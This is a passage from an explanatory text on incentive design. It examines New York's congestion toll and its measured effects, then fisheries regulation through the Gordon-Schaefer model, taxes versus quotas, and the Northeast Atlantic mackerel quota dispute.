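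Cook and colleagues use the changes in prices and travel times to put bounds on drivers' overall gain or loss, treating tolled and untolled trips separately. They can't give a single figure because the data don't show how much people valued the trips they gave up. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone values an hour at $30. A driver who still enters the zone is then about $7.30 a day worse off. A driver who has stopped going loses between nothing and $7.30 a day, because anyone who stood to lose more would have paid the toll. If 11 out of every 100 drivers stop, the original 100 together lose between $650 and $730 a day.

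A half-hour trip outside the zone that becomes 1% faster saves 18 seconds, worth 15 cents at the same rate. It takes about 50 such trips to offset one paying driver's loss, or about 19 if people value an hour at $60. Cook and colleagues conclude that the gains on unpriced trips are tiny for each driver but dominate the total because there are so many such trips. The region has 22 million residents, and fewer than 300,000 private cars and vans enter the zone on a weekday.

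These sums leave out the toll revenue, which a utilitarian designer would count as a transfer and not as a loss.

### Is $9 the right price?

New York's estimates allow a rough guess at the marginal-cost toll. The state reports that 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year. If traffic inside fell by the same proportion and speeds rose by 11%, each 1% cut in traffic shortened travel times by about 0.9%. A car then delays other drivers by a total of about 0.9 minutes for every minute it spends in the zone. If their time is worth $30 an hour, the delay costs them $27 for each hour the car is driven there, so the $9 toll covers the delay caused by 20 minutes of driving.

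This estimate is crude because entries are a poor measure of how many vehicles are on the streets at once, and because it ignores the delay on the approach roads, which would justify a higher toll. Even so, it shows where the actual charge differs from the theoretical one. A commuter who drives for ten minutes to a garage pays more than the cost of the delay they cause inside the zone, while a van that makes deliveries there all afternoon pays much less. The law doesn't allow the MTA to charge a passenger car for entry more than once a day. The rate is the same at 5am as at 5pm, even though the afternoon has historically been the most congested time.

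The fees for taxis and ride-hailing cars depart furthest from the theory. A fee of $1.50 covers just over three minutes of driving at the same rate. Ostrovsky and Yang, cited by Cook and colleagues, argue that these fees are too low, because a taxi trip probably causes as much congestion as a private car trip.

The lower price also reduced traffic less than planners had expected. METRO Magazine reported that the official assessment forecast 15.4% to 19.9% fewer vehicles, depending on the toll structure. The actual fall of 11% still meets the 10% target.

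### Taxis that got slower

SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of public traffic records, compares several measures of traffic speed. The city's measure of yellow taxi speed in the core of Manhattan fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records. But the state's before-and-after figures show vehicles in the zone moving 4% faster in 2025.

The state's 4% and the Google Maps estimate of 11% are compatible, because the first compares 2025 with the past and the second with a projection. If they covered the same vehicles and hours, together they would imply that traffic would have slowed by about 6% without the toll. The taxi figure is harder to reconcile with these because it covers only one fleet and had already declined through the 2010s, even though the number of vehicles entering the core has dropped by about a quarter since the late 1990s. Speed also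 depends on how far vehicles drive inside the core and how much road space they have, which counts at the boundary don't measure.

Weekday entries have not rebounded. Between March and mid-September 2026, they were 3.4% lower than in the same months of 2025. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and for-hire vehicles, which pay the small fees, rose by 2% and now make up more than a third of the total.

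Estimates of the charge's effect on business depend on the choice of comparison too. Cook and colleagues used other cities as controls and found no detectable effect on spending in shops and restaurants or on the number of people in the zone. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) notes that other cities may have different daily rhythms, but that comparing neighbourhoods within New York is also risky because the toll affects the neighbourhoods used for comparison. Ignoring this can reverse the sign of the estimated effect on Manhattan's economy. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) has the same problem because it compares traffic in the zone with traffic in untolled parts of the city. If the toll also reduces traffic in those parts, the comparison understates its effect.

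### Air quality

The city's health department reported in August 2026 that the charge had made almost no difference to air quality in its first year. According to Spangler (2026), *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air*, researchers compared levels of four traffic-related pollutants with estimates of what they would have been without the toll. Their control was an expressway where the charge had not changed traffic. Almost none of the differences were statistically significant, either in the zone or near the highways where residents had feared that trucks would be diverted.

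A Cornell University team, by contrast, had estimated that fine particles in the zone fell by 22% between January and June 2025 (Harvey, 2025, *Congestion pricing is working in New York City*). That is hard to reconcile with the health department's figure that traffic produces about 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions. If that share also holds in the zone, cutting traffic by a tenth would remove between 1% and 2% of these emissions, and even banning all vehicles would remove less than 22%. The Cornell figure concerns daily peaks, which may respond more strongly than averages. Still, the null result looks more plausible, and Cook and colleagues also found no detectable change in fine particles.

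The charge's effect on air quality in the South Bronx is still disputed. A study led by a Columbia University researcher associated the charge with more particle pollution there, but the health department found no increase. The MTA has committed $70 million to reducing pollution in the Bronx, which has some of the country's highest asthma rates (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds*).

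### Ambulances

Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, studied about 1.6 million ambulance calls. They compared calls on either side of 60th Street before and after the toll began, because places so close together should differ little apart from the charge. Ambulance journeys just inside the zone became 63 to 70 seconds (5% to 6%) shorter. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Report Shows Yet Another Benefit to Congestion Pricing*, the journey to hospital became 54 to 59 seconds shorter and the journey to the patient only 7 to 9.

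The fire department, which runs the ambulances, disputed this. It said the average response to life-threatening emergencies in the zone took 9 minutes 21 seconds in 2025, 57 seconds longer than in 2024. Response times also rose everywhere else in the city, and the department blamed staffing and call volume.

Both sets of figures could be right. The department's comparison over time includes everything that changed between the two years, and a response time normally ends when the ambulance reaches the patient, so it would miss the hospital journey, which accounts for nearly all the estimated gain. The estimate for that journey is also the study's main weakness, because in March 2025 the department began requiring crews to take patients to the nearest hospital, which would have shortened journeys with or without a toll. Chikish and colleagues argue that the boundary comparison accounts for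 this because the rule applied on both sides of 60th Street, but that holds only if the rule shortened journeys equally on both sides. The gain was also inconsistent deeper inside the zone, so the result is safest read as a finding about the area near the boundary.

### Who pays, and who gets the money

Cook and colleagues grouped neighbourhoods into five bands by household income and found that trips into the zone sped up by 8% to 9% from every band. The revised estimates are smaller but still similar across incomes. However, a $9 charge takes a larger share of a small income, and people with less money are less likely to think saving three minutes is worth the charge. Low-income residents pay half the charge after their first ten trips in a month.

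Most travellers never face the charge. MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Final Environmental Assessment* (2023) reports that 85% of commuters to the zone use public transport and 11% use motor vehicles. Jalota and colleagues warn that tolls without refunds widen inequality, but their warning applies when everyone makes the same trip by road, which is far from true in New York.

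In the theory, drivers get the toll revenue back, but New York spends it on public transport. Under rules in the New York State Senate's *Additional powers and provisions in relation to central business district tolling program*, the revenue enters a separate fund, which can repay bonds. Toll payers have no right to a refund from it. Of the capital spending the fund supports, 80% goes to the city's subways and buses and 10% to each of the two commuter railroads. The MTA collected $468 million in the first ten months.

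A designer who wants to help the worst-off traveller could defend this arrangement, since that person is more likely to be on a bus than in a car, though they benefit only once the projects are finished. It fails the individual rationality test, because a driver without a good train alternative pays $9 and gets little back. The MTA's stated purpose was to reduce congestion "in a manner that will generate revenue", so it never promised to leave every driver at least as well off.

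### London, Stockholm and Milan

London introduced a congestion charge in 2003, well before New York. Studies reviewed by Cook and colleagues found that traffic, pollution and accidents fell in central London, and that central traffic also fell in Stockholm and Milan. Evidence about the surrounding roads is mixed. Traffic fell on untolled roads leading into central London, and seems to have done so in New York, but it rose in Milan on roads that drivers could use to avoid the centre. In Stockholm, 36% of residents supported the charge before it began and 66% supported it a year later. In New York, 29% supported it in December 2024, and Cook and colleagues cite two studies that found voters there became more favourable after the launch.

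### In the courts

The federal government approved the toll under President Biden and has tried to end it under President Trump. In February 2025 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told New York to stop charging. The state refused and the MTA sued. In March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman ruled for the MTA, and the government appealed in June.

*Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026) describes the two arguments in the appeal. The first is that the case concerns a contract and belongs in a specialised court for claims against the federal government. The second is that an agency that has approved a toll has an inherent power to withdraw that approval. If the second argument succeeded, no city could count on keeping a toll that needed federal approval, however well the toll worked.

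The same appeals court, the Second Circuit, had already rejected a separate challenge in July 2026. Two suburban counties had claimed that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*.

On 18 November the transportation department offered $100 million in grants for reducing congestion, and its announcement listed charges like New York's among the eligible projects. The MTA's lawyers promptly told the appeals court. *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (Meyer and Colon, 2026) reports that the department later removed those words from the online version, and that the law requires it to accept applications for such projects but not to fund them. At the start of December 2026 the government's appeal was still pending and drivers were still paying $9.

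## A fishing tax that keeps a minimum stock

Unlike a traffic jam, which clears overnight, an overfished sea can take years to recover, so each year's catch affects what every fisher earns later. The lake example in the first section left this out, because boats there only reduced one another's catch on the same day. A designer who regulates a real fishery has to track the stock over time, and may also require it to stay above a minimum.

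### The Gordon-Schaefer model

The usual starting point is a model named after H. Scott Gordon, an economist, and Milner Schaefer, a biologist, who worked on it in the 1950s. Molina (2017), in *The Economics of Fisheries Management Course Notes*, describes it as the basis of management for most of the world's fisheries. A stock of $x$ fish grows each year by

$$g(x) = r\,x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right).$$

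Here $r$ is the growth rate when fish are few, and $K$ is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the sea can support. The stock grows slowly when there are few fish to breed or when it is near $K$, and fastest at $K/2$. Fishers who put in effort $E$, such as a number of boats, catch $qEx$, where $q$ is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches in a year. Fish sell at a price $p$, and each unit of effort costs $c$.

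Let $r = 0.4$, $K = 100$, $q = 0.01$, $p = 10$ and $c = 2$. A stock stays steady when the catch equals its growth, so the largest catch that can continue indefinitely is 10 a year, from a stock of 50. Biologists call this the maximum sustainable yield.

A unit of effort earns $pqx - c$, which here is $0.1x - 2$. If anyone may fish, boats arrive as long as this is positive and leave when it is negative, so the stock settles at

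$$x = \frac{c}{pq} = 20.$$

Under open access, the fleet uses 32 units of effort to catch 6.4 units of fish, which sell for 64 and cost 64 to catch, so nobody makes a profit. Neither $r$ nor $K$ appears in the formula for the stock, so a more fertile sea attracts more boats until the stock is back at 20.

A designer can raise the stock by charging a tax $\tau$ on each unit of fish landed. Boats then stop arriving when $(p - \tau)qx = c$, and the tax that holds a chosen floor is

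$$\tau = p - \frac{c}{q \cdot \text{floor}}.$$

For a minimum stock of 50, the tax is 6. The fleet shrinks to 20 units of effort and lands 10 a year, more than before. Fish sales bring in 100, fishing costs 40, and the remaining 60 goes to the treasury. Fishers earn no profit with or without the tax. A refund paid to each boat would not change that, because it would attract more boats, so the money has to go to people whether or not they fish.

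The change also takes time. At a stock of 20, a boat earns 0.8 per unit of effort after tax, but that effort costs 2, so all fishing stops until the stock reaches 50, which takes about three and a half years. To keep crews working during the recovery, a designer would have to phase the tax in and accept that the stock would recover more slowly.

Joint profit, counting the treasury's share, is $0.04(x - 20)(100 - x)$ at a steady stock of $x$. It peaks at 64 when the stock is 60, halfway between 20 and 100. This point, the maximum economic yield, is above 50 because fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them. A tax of 6.67 keeps the stock there. Molina adds that the calculation changes where fishers have no other work, since their wages are then not a real cost to society. If half of $c$ were such wages, the best stock would fall from 60 to 55.

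### Four firms with licences

Suppose now that only four firms may fish. Each chooses an amount of effort and keeps to it, and the stock settles at $100 - 2.5E$, where $E$ is their total effort. Firm $i$ then earns

$$R_i = e_i\,(8 - 0.25E)$$

a year. This has the same form as the reward on the lake, and the same form as the profit of a firm in a simple oligopoly. In the Nash equilibrium each firm uses 6.4 units of effort, 25.6 in all, which leaves a stock of 36 and a joint profit of about 41. With $n$ firms the total is $32n/(n+1)$. A single firm uses 16 units and keeps the stock at 60, while a very large number of firms comes close to open access.

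A tax on effort can correct this. At the joint optimum each firm uses 4 units, so an extra unit by one firm costs its rivals 0.25 on each of their combined 12 units. The corrective tax is therefore 3, which restores the stock to 60. A tax of 1.75 is enough to keep the stock at the floor of 50.

| Regime | Effort | Stock | Catch | Joint profit | Part paid in tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access, no tax | 32 | 20 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
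| Open access, landing tax of 6 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Four firms, no tax | 25.6 | 36 | 9.2 | 41 | 0 |
| Four firms, effort tax of 1.75 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Four firms, effort tax of 3 | 16 | 60 | 9.6 | 64 | 48 |

Without a refund, the tax of 3 leaves each firm with 4 a year, down from about 10. If the designer returns the revenue in equal shares that don't depend on a firm's own effort, each firm gets 16.

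The designer needs to know how many firms there are. A landing tax of 6, which holds the stock at 50 under open access, would hold it at 60 with four firms, because four firms already limit their catch a little.

All this assumes a fixed price. Where a few firms supply a local market, each has another reason to hold back, since a smaller catch sells for more. Knechtel (2021), in *Intermediate Market Power as a Mechanism for Managing Common-Pool Resources*, argues that this restraint can offset the tendency to overfish, so that for some number of firms the long-run stock is the one a planner would choose. A monopolist would keep more fish than that. Hartwick (1980), in *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria*, let boats enter and leave, found several possible equilibria both with and without cooperation, and could not conclude that competition always means more boats and fewer fish.

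### What the floor costs

A designer who maximises yearly profit keeps a stock of 60 fish, so a minimum of 50 changes nothing. The minimum has an effect once the designer values future profit less than present profit.

Treat the stock as an asset. Catching one more unit now brings in $p - c/(qx)$, which the owner could invest at a yearly rate $\rho$. Leaving it in the sea changes next year's growth by $g'(x)$, and it also makes the whole yearly catch a little cheaper, because fish are easier to find. The owner is indifferent when

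$$\rho\left(p - \frac{c}{qx}\right) = g'(x)\left(p - \frac{c}{qx}\right) + \frac{c\,g(x)}{q\,x^2}.$$

The mathematician Colin Clark derived this rule in the 1970s, and for this model he solved it exactly:

$$x^* = \frac{K}{4}\left[A + \sqrt{A^2 + \frac{8c\rho}{pqKr}}\,\right], \qquad A = \frac{c}{pqK} + 1 - \frac{\rho}{r}.$$

With $\rho = 0$ this gives 60. With $\rho = 0.2$ it gives about 46, and the floor of 50 now binds.

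At the minimum stock of 50, growth is at its peak, so one more unit of fish in the sea adds nothing to growth. It does save 0.8 a year in fishing costs, which is worth 4 at a discount rate of 20%. Landing the fish today is worth 6, so an owner left alone would land it. The landing tax of 6 includes an ordinary corrective tax of 4 for the harm that a catch does to later profits. The other 2 is the shadow price of the minimum stock, which is what the designer would gain per unit of fish from lowering the minimum slightly.

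The tax formula for an open-access fleet does not include the discount rate, so the required tax is 6 whatever the rate. At discount rates below about 13%, profit alone justifies keeping a stock of at least 50. At higher rates, the designer needs a reason other than profit for part of the tax, such as the value of the species itself or distrust of the growth estimate.

The gap can be very large for fish that breed slowly. If $r$ were 0.1 and the discount rate still 0.2, the owner would keep a stock of only 29. If fishing also cost nothing, the owner would fish the stock to extinction and invest the money. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, say this is theoretically possible for extremely slow-growing species but rare in practice. They cite work finding that, on reasonable assumptions, the most profitable stock is larger than the one that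 gives the maximum sustainable yield.

### A floor written into law

American law has included a stock floor since 1996. Under the Magnuson-Stevens Act, regulators set a minimum stock size for each species, often half the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield, which would be 25 in the model. If a stock falls below this minimum, regulators must adopt a plan to rebuild it to the full level, 50 in the model, normally within ten years. The floor triggers this plan but does not guarantee that the stock stays above the minimum.

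Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, measured the rule's effect by comparing depleted American stocks with depleted stocks in the European Union, which adopted similar rules only in 2013 and put them fully into effect in 2020. Stocks with rebuilding plans grew by 52% relative to the European ones. In a second comparison, of the same American stocks before and after 1996, the quantity of fish more than doubled.

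At least 69% of the rebuilt stocks also had a higher present value of revenue than in simulations without the policy. Including the stocks that never recovered would lower that figure. Recovery was stronger where fishers kept to their catch limits, but fishers in New England often exceeded theirs. Some boats moved to healthier stocks nearby, and seafood imports rose, so some of the fishing pressure may have moved elsewhere.

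### The floor as the goal

A profit-maximiser maximises profit subject to the minimum stock. In viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, the only objective is to satisfy the constraints. The designer lists conditions that must hold for ever and looks for the starting points from which some policy can satisfy them all. These points form the viability kernel.

Suppose the conditions are a stock of at least 50 and a yearly profit of at least 62. A stock of 51 meets the first condition, but it can sustain a profit of only about 61. To earn 62, the fleet must catch slightly more than the stock grows, so the stock shrinks until it falls below 50. The fishery can keep meeting both conditions only if it starts with a stock of at least about 53, the lower solution of $0.04(x - 20)(100 - x) = 62$. If the required profit were 40, any stock of at least 50 would be enough.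 If it were 65, no stock would be enough, and the designer would have to relax or drop one of the conditions.

This approach needs no discount rate and no price for the minimum stock, which suits a designer who cannot justify either. But it gives no reason to choose one policy inside the kernel over another, so a stock of 60 with a profit of 64 and a stock of 55 with a profit of 63 are equally acceptable. When growth is random, there may be no policy that is certain to satisfy the conditions, and the designer then has to accept one that satisfies them with a high enough probability. *A Market Mechanism for Sustainable and Efficient Resource Use under Uncertainty* cites a 2009 paper by Stefan Baumgärtner and Martin Quaas that proposes viability as a criterion of strong sustainability under uncertainty.

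### When the players watch the stock

The four firms chose a level of effort once and kept to it, but real players see the stock change and respond. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that respond in this way, with no designer above them. The countries that fish Northeast Atlantic mackerel also have no designer.

Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, set out the solution. If the two countries leave $s$ fish in the sea this year, next year's stock is $s^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and units chosen so that the unfished stock is 1. Each country's yearly reward is the logarithm of its catch, and next year's reward counts $\delta$ times as much as this year's. In equilibrium each country catches a fixed share of whatever stock it finds:

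$$\frac{1 - \alpha\delta}{2 - \alpha\delta} \ \text{ in rivalry}, \qquad \frac{1 - \alpha\delta}{2} \ \text{ in cooperation}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$, rival countries each take 35.5% of the stock a year and cooperating countries each take 27.5%. The long-run stock is 0.29 if they compete and 0.45 if they cooperate, so rivals catch about 17% less a year even though they take a larger share.

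A country has less reason to leave fish in the sea if its rival will catch part of the stock they grow into. Amir and Nannerup show that this problem disappears if both countries must commit at the start to a complete schedule of future catches. The rival's catch is then fixed, so any extra fish go to the country that left them, and the equilibrium is the same as under cooperation. They suggest that a regulator could require such schedules. However, the idea depends on the stock behaving as predicted. If the stock shrank below the minimum, a country might still have to take the catch it chose years earlier.

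Threats can also discourage overfishing. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987), each country remembers the past and goes back to competing for good if the other overfishes. In the example, this threat sustains full cooperation if $\delta$ is above about 0.55, so the countries need to be only moderately patient.

Rivalry can also destroy a stock that cooperation would preserve. Suppose the fish left in the sea multiply by 1.15 each year, with $\delta = 0.9$ as before. Cooperating countries leave 90% of the stock, which then grows by 3.5% a year. Rivals leave 82%, and the stock shrinks by about 6% a year towards zero. Masoudi and Santugini (2014), in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*, found that when one country's demand is expected to grow, it saves fish for later and its rival responds by catching more now, whereas cooperating countries would both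 catch less.

*The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk* (Walker, Weikard and Richter, 2015) studies whether the danger of collapse can hold a fishing pact together. In its version of the game, a smaller stock is more likely to collapse for good, and certain to collapse below a critical level. If a country that leaves the pact counts only its long-run earnings, the pact can hold for any number of countries, because leaving can end with no fish at all. If the country also counts its profits while the stock is running down, the pact holds only between two countries, and only with slow-growing fish and a low discount rate. The second version is closer to how a government would reason, and it suggests that the danger of collapse alone is unlikely to protect a minimum stock.

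### A tax or a quota

With perfect information, the designer can hold the stock at 50 either by charging 6 per unit landed or by limiting the total catch to 10 a year. The limit can be divided into individual transferable quotas, which are rights to a share of the catch that fishers can trade. The right to land one unit then sells for 6, the same as the tax. The profit of 60 a year goes to the treasury under the tax, and to whoever receives the quotas if they are given out free.

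The designer also needs to know different things to set each one. The tax depends on price, cost and catchability, while the quota depends on how fast the fish grow. If $r$ is really 0.3, the tax of 6 still holds the stock at 50, with fewer boats and a catch of 7.5. A fixed quota of 10, however, exceeds the largest possible growth, so the stock falls every year until the designer lowers the quota. If better equipment instead halves the cost of fishing, the quota still works, but the tax of 6 holds a stock of only 25, and the designer must raise the tax to 8 to keep the stock at 50.

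Weitzman (2002), in *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks*, found that a fee does better than a quota when the regulator must set either one before knowing how many young fish will join the stock that season. In the model, a fleet paying a fee of 6 per unit stops fishing once the stock falls to 50, whether the season began with 60 fish or 100, because further fish would cost more to catch than they bring in. A quota of 30, set for an expected stock of 80, would leave 30 fish in the first case and 70 in the second.

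Unexpected prices can reverse the result. If fish unexpectedly sell for 12, the fleet paying a tax of 6 keeps fishing until only 33 are left. At a price of 8, it does not fish at all. In simulations, Hannesson and Kennedy (2005), *Landing Fees versus Fish Quotas*, confirmed Weitzman's result for uncertain growth and imprecise stock estimates, but found that quotas can do better when prices or the availability of fish vary.

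For uncertainty about costs, Weitzman had given a general rule in 1974, in a paper on pollution. The advantage of a tax over a quota is

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2\,(B'' + C'')}{2\,C''^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, $C''$ is the slope of marginal cost and $B''$, which is zero or negative, the slope of marginal benefit. A tax is better if marginal cost is the steeper of the two. A fleet that sells on a world market faces a nearly constant price, so $B''$ is close to zero and the rule favours a tax. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, showed that this carries over to fish such as herring, which swim in shoals and cost about the same to catch whether the stock is large or small. It may not carry over to cod, which spread out and become harder to find as they become rarer. The Gordon-Schaefer model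 describes fish of the second sort.

Even so, governments have overwhelmingly chosen quotas. Jensen and Vestergaard cite a count from 2000 of about 55 fisheries under individual quotas and none under taxes, which they call surprising in light of their analysis. The 60 of profit probably explains much of this, since fishing firms have good reason to support a policy that gives the profit to them rather than to the state.

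### Do individual quotas prevent collapse?

A limit on the total catch, without individual shares, brings back the race that open access begins, because everyone hurries to land as much as possible before the fishery closes. Knechtel recounts that the Alaskan halibut season shrank to a handful of 24-hour periods a year, and crews went out in dangerous weather because they could not wait. Individual quotas replaced the race in 1995. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) found in *Catch shares slow the race to fish* that such quotas lengthen fishing seasons across the United States. According to a description written for Sea Grant, an American marine research programme, they paired every fishery that had adopted quotas and had monthly data with a similar fishery without quotas.

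It is harder to establish whether individual quotas also protect the fish. In theory they should, because a quota is a share of the catch and gains value as the stock recovers, so its owner has a reason to accept lower catches now.

Costello and colleagues tested this on 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had individual transferable quotas by the end. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch so far. By 2003 about 27% of the world's fisheries counted as collapsed, and the rate was about half as high among those with individual quotas as among the others. Using a simple regression, they estimated the reduction at 13.7 percentage points.

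Fisheries with quotas might have differed from others even before the quotas, since many are in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello and colleagues therefore matched them with similar fisheries by ecosystem, genus or species. In these comparisons, each year under quotas lowered the probability of collapse by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, which roughly cancelled the yearly rise of 0.5 points in fisheries without quotas. They calculated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse in 2003.

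Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, raised several objections to the 2008 study. Governments may adopt quotas because a fishery is doing well and there is profit to share out, or because it is in crisis, and matching fisheries by species or region does not correct for either reason. The study could not separate the effect of individual shares from that of the total catch limit that comes with them. It also inferred the stock from the catch, although a catch can fall because demand or the rules have changed. Lawson and Smith (2023), in *A synthetic control approach*, similarly note that regulators usually impose total catch limits on stocks that are already depleted.

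Isaksen and Richter's own study covers 7,234 combinations of species and national fishing zone and counts every type of quota system, tradable or not. They compared changes over time in fisheries with and without quotas, but found that the two groups were already on different paths before the quotas began, which biases the comparison. They added controls for conditions that changed over time, such as income and sea temperature. They also looked for a cause of quota adoption unrelated to the state of the fish, and chose whether a country had quota systems for other things, such as forests, water, hunting or pollution.

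Quotas still lowered the probability of collapse by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, or about 0.6 points a year, slightly more than the earlier estimate. They had almost no effect in the first decade, but the reduction was about 7 points after 15 years, 11 after 20 and 21 after 26. The choice of outside cause is the weak point, because a country with quotas for hunting and pollution may also be better at enforcing rules and counting fish, which would protect stocks even without fishing quotas.

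Studies that measure fish stocks directly have found less benefit from quotas. Isaksen and Richter review several, including one of 20 stocks in which quotas sometimes raised the quantity of fish, sometimes lowered it and sometimes did neither. Tim Essington's study of 15 North American stocks found steadier catches but no change in average stock size. *New study finds catch shares improve consistency, not health, of fisheries* (2009) quotes Essington as saying that nobody yet knew how far quotas help to end overfishing. Isaksen and Richter's own estimates from measured stocks were in the same direction as their main result but were not statistically significant.

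Costello and Corbett Grainger later found that individual quotas help overfished stocks but not healthy ones, which may reconcile these findings. Their result fits the model, in which a stock at the profitable level needs no correction. An average over well-managed stocks from rich countries, which are the ones with good measurements, would then show little effect.

Isaksen and Richter found that quotas work better when fishers can trade them, when the law protects ownership strongly and when the species is valuable and grows fast. Fast-growing fish are common in warm waters such as those of Southeast Asia and Central America, but strong legal protection is more typical of countries with colder seas. Few fisheries that still lack quotas have both fast-growing fish and strong legal protection.

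## Northeast Atlantic mackerel, a shared stock with no single regulator

No regulator can tax every boat that catches Northeast Atlantic mackerel, which is fished from Gibraltar to Greenland. By contrast, New York can charge any car that crosses 60th Street, and a fisheries ministry can tax every boat that lands fish in its ports. Six "coastal states" share the mackerel stock: the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russian boats catch it too, mostly in international waters. Each government sets a quota for its own fleet and cannot tax or limit anyone else's.

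In its general form, incentive design assumes a party that can modify every agent's reward. The mackerel fishery has only an adviser, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body that estimates the stock each year and recommends a catch. Like the designer of the fishing tax, ICES has a model of the stock and a minimum level for it, but it cannot change what any fleet earns.

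### From a stock estimate to a catch

ICES measures the stock by the total weight of fish old enough to spawn. In ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), the limit level, $B_{\lim}$, is 3.07 million tonnes. This is the smallest spawning stock that has produced plenty of young fish in the past, so below it ICES expects breeding to suffer. Because any estimate of the stock may be too high, ICES adds a margin for error to get a precautionary level:

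$$B_{pa} = B_{\lim}\,e^{1.65\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$, the uncertainty of the estimate, is 0.179 for mackerel, so $B_{pa}$ is 4.12 million tonnes. If the estimate equals $B_{pa}$, there is about a 5% chance that the true stock is below the limit.

ICES also needs a target for fishing mortality, $F$, the rate at which fishing kills fish. For mackerel the target, $F_{MSY}$, is 0.191, which would remove about 17% of fish aged four to eight in a year if nothing else killed them. ICES recommends this rate only while the spawning stock $S$ is above a trigger level, which for mackerel equals $B_{pa}$. Below the trigger, it reduces the rate in proportion to the stock:

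$$F = F_{MSY} \times \min\left(1, \frac{S}{B_{trigger}}\right).$$

In 2025 the spawning stock was 2.74 million tonnes, so the formula gave a rate of 0.127 and a catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026. But the stock was below $B_{\lim}$, where ICES applies a stricter test, so ICES instead recommended 174,357 tonnes, the catch that gave the stock an even chance of being back above the limit in 2027.

| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Basis | Forecast stock in 2027 (million tonnes) | Chance that it is below the limit |
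|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fishing | 3.22 | 39% |
| 174,357 | Even chance of recovery to the limit | 3.07 | 50% |
| 299,010 | Proportional formula | 2.96 | 57% |
| 435,390 | Full target rate | 2.85 | 65% |
| 755,143 | Same catch as in 2025 | 2.59 | 79% |

ICES had to assume the numbers of two- and three-year-old fish, which made up more than 40% of the stock forecast for 2027. It based its assumption on recent years, which had been poor for young fish. The Pelagic Advisory Council (2026), through which the fishing industry and other groups advise the European Commission, objected that the committee that drafted the advice had overruled ICES's own expert group, which had preferred a longer period starting in 2014.

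In 2025 ICES revised its assumption about how many mackerel die of natural causes, which raised its estimates of the stock, past and present. Parts of the industry concluded that boats could safely catch far more, but Norway's Institute of Marine Research rejected that claim (FiskerForum, 2026). The revision also raised the limit and trigger levels and lowered the target rate, so a larger estimate did not by itself justify a larger catch.

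### Quotas that don't fit together

The dispute began when mackerel moved into Icelandic waters, where they had been almost unknown. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how the fish swam north in the early 2000s looking for colder water. Icelandic boats landed 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008. Faroese landings rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. The countries that already fished for mackerel could not agree on a new division of the catch that gave the newcomers a share.

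There has been no internationally agreed total quota since 2010. ICES publishes the sum of the quotas that governments set for themselves, shown here in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | ICES advice | Sum of quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
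| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (estimate) | 31% |
| 2026 | 174 | over 305 | about 400 (expected) | about 130% |

The quota figure for 2026 counts only five parties, the four that signed an agreement in December 2025 and Russia.

Catches have exceeded the advice by 39% on average since 2010, but from 2020 to 2025 they never exceeded the sum of the governments' quotas. Those quotas were too high, adding up to 152% of the advised catch in 2023, so better policing at sea would have changed little.

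Over the same period the spawning stock collapsed, from nearly 13 million tonnes in 2014 to about 3 million in 2025 on ICES's estimates.

### The agreement of December 2025

Norway, the Faroe Islands and the UK agreed on mackerel quotas in June 2024 (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024). On 15 December 2025 the three signed a new agreement with Iceland. The *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a total catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, of which the UK gets 30.55%, Norway 26.40%, the Faroe Islands 12.00% and Iceland 10.50%. These shares include transfers and adjustments that moved about 5% of the total catch from the other three to the UK.

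The four took their total catch from ICES's list of scenarios. They chose the one given by the proportional formula, so they accepted the target rate and the trigger but dropped the stricter test for a stock below the limit. On ICES's forecast, dropping the test would add 125,000 tonnes to the catch, but leave the stock about 3% smaller in 2027 and raise the chance that it would still be below the limit from 50% to 57%.

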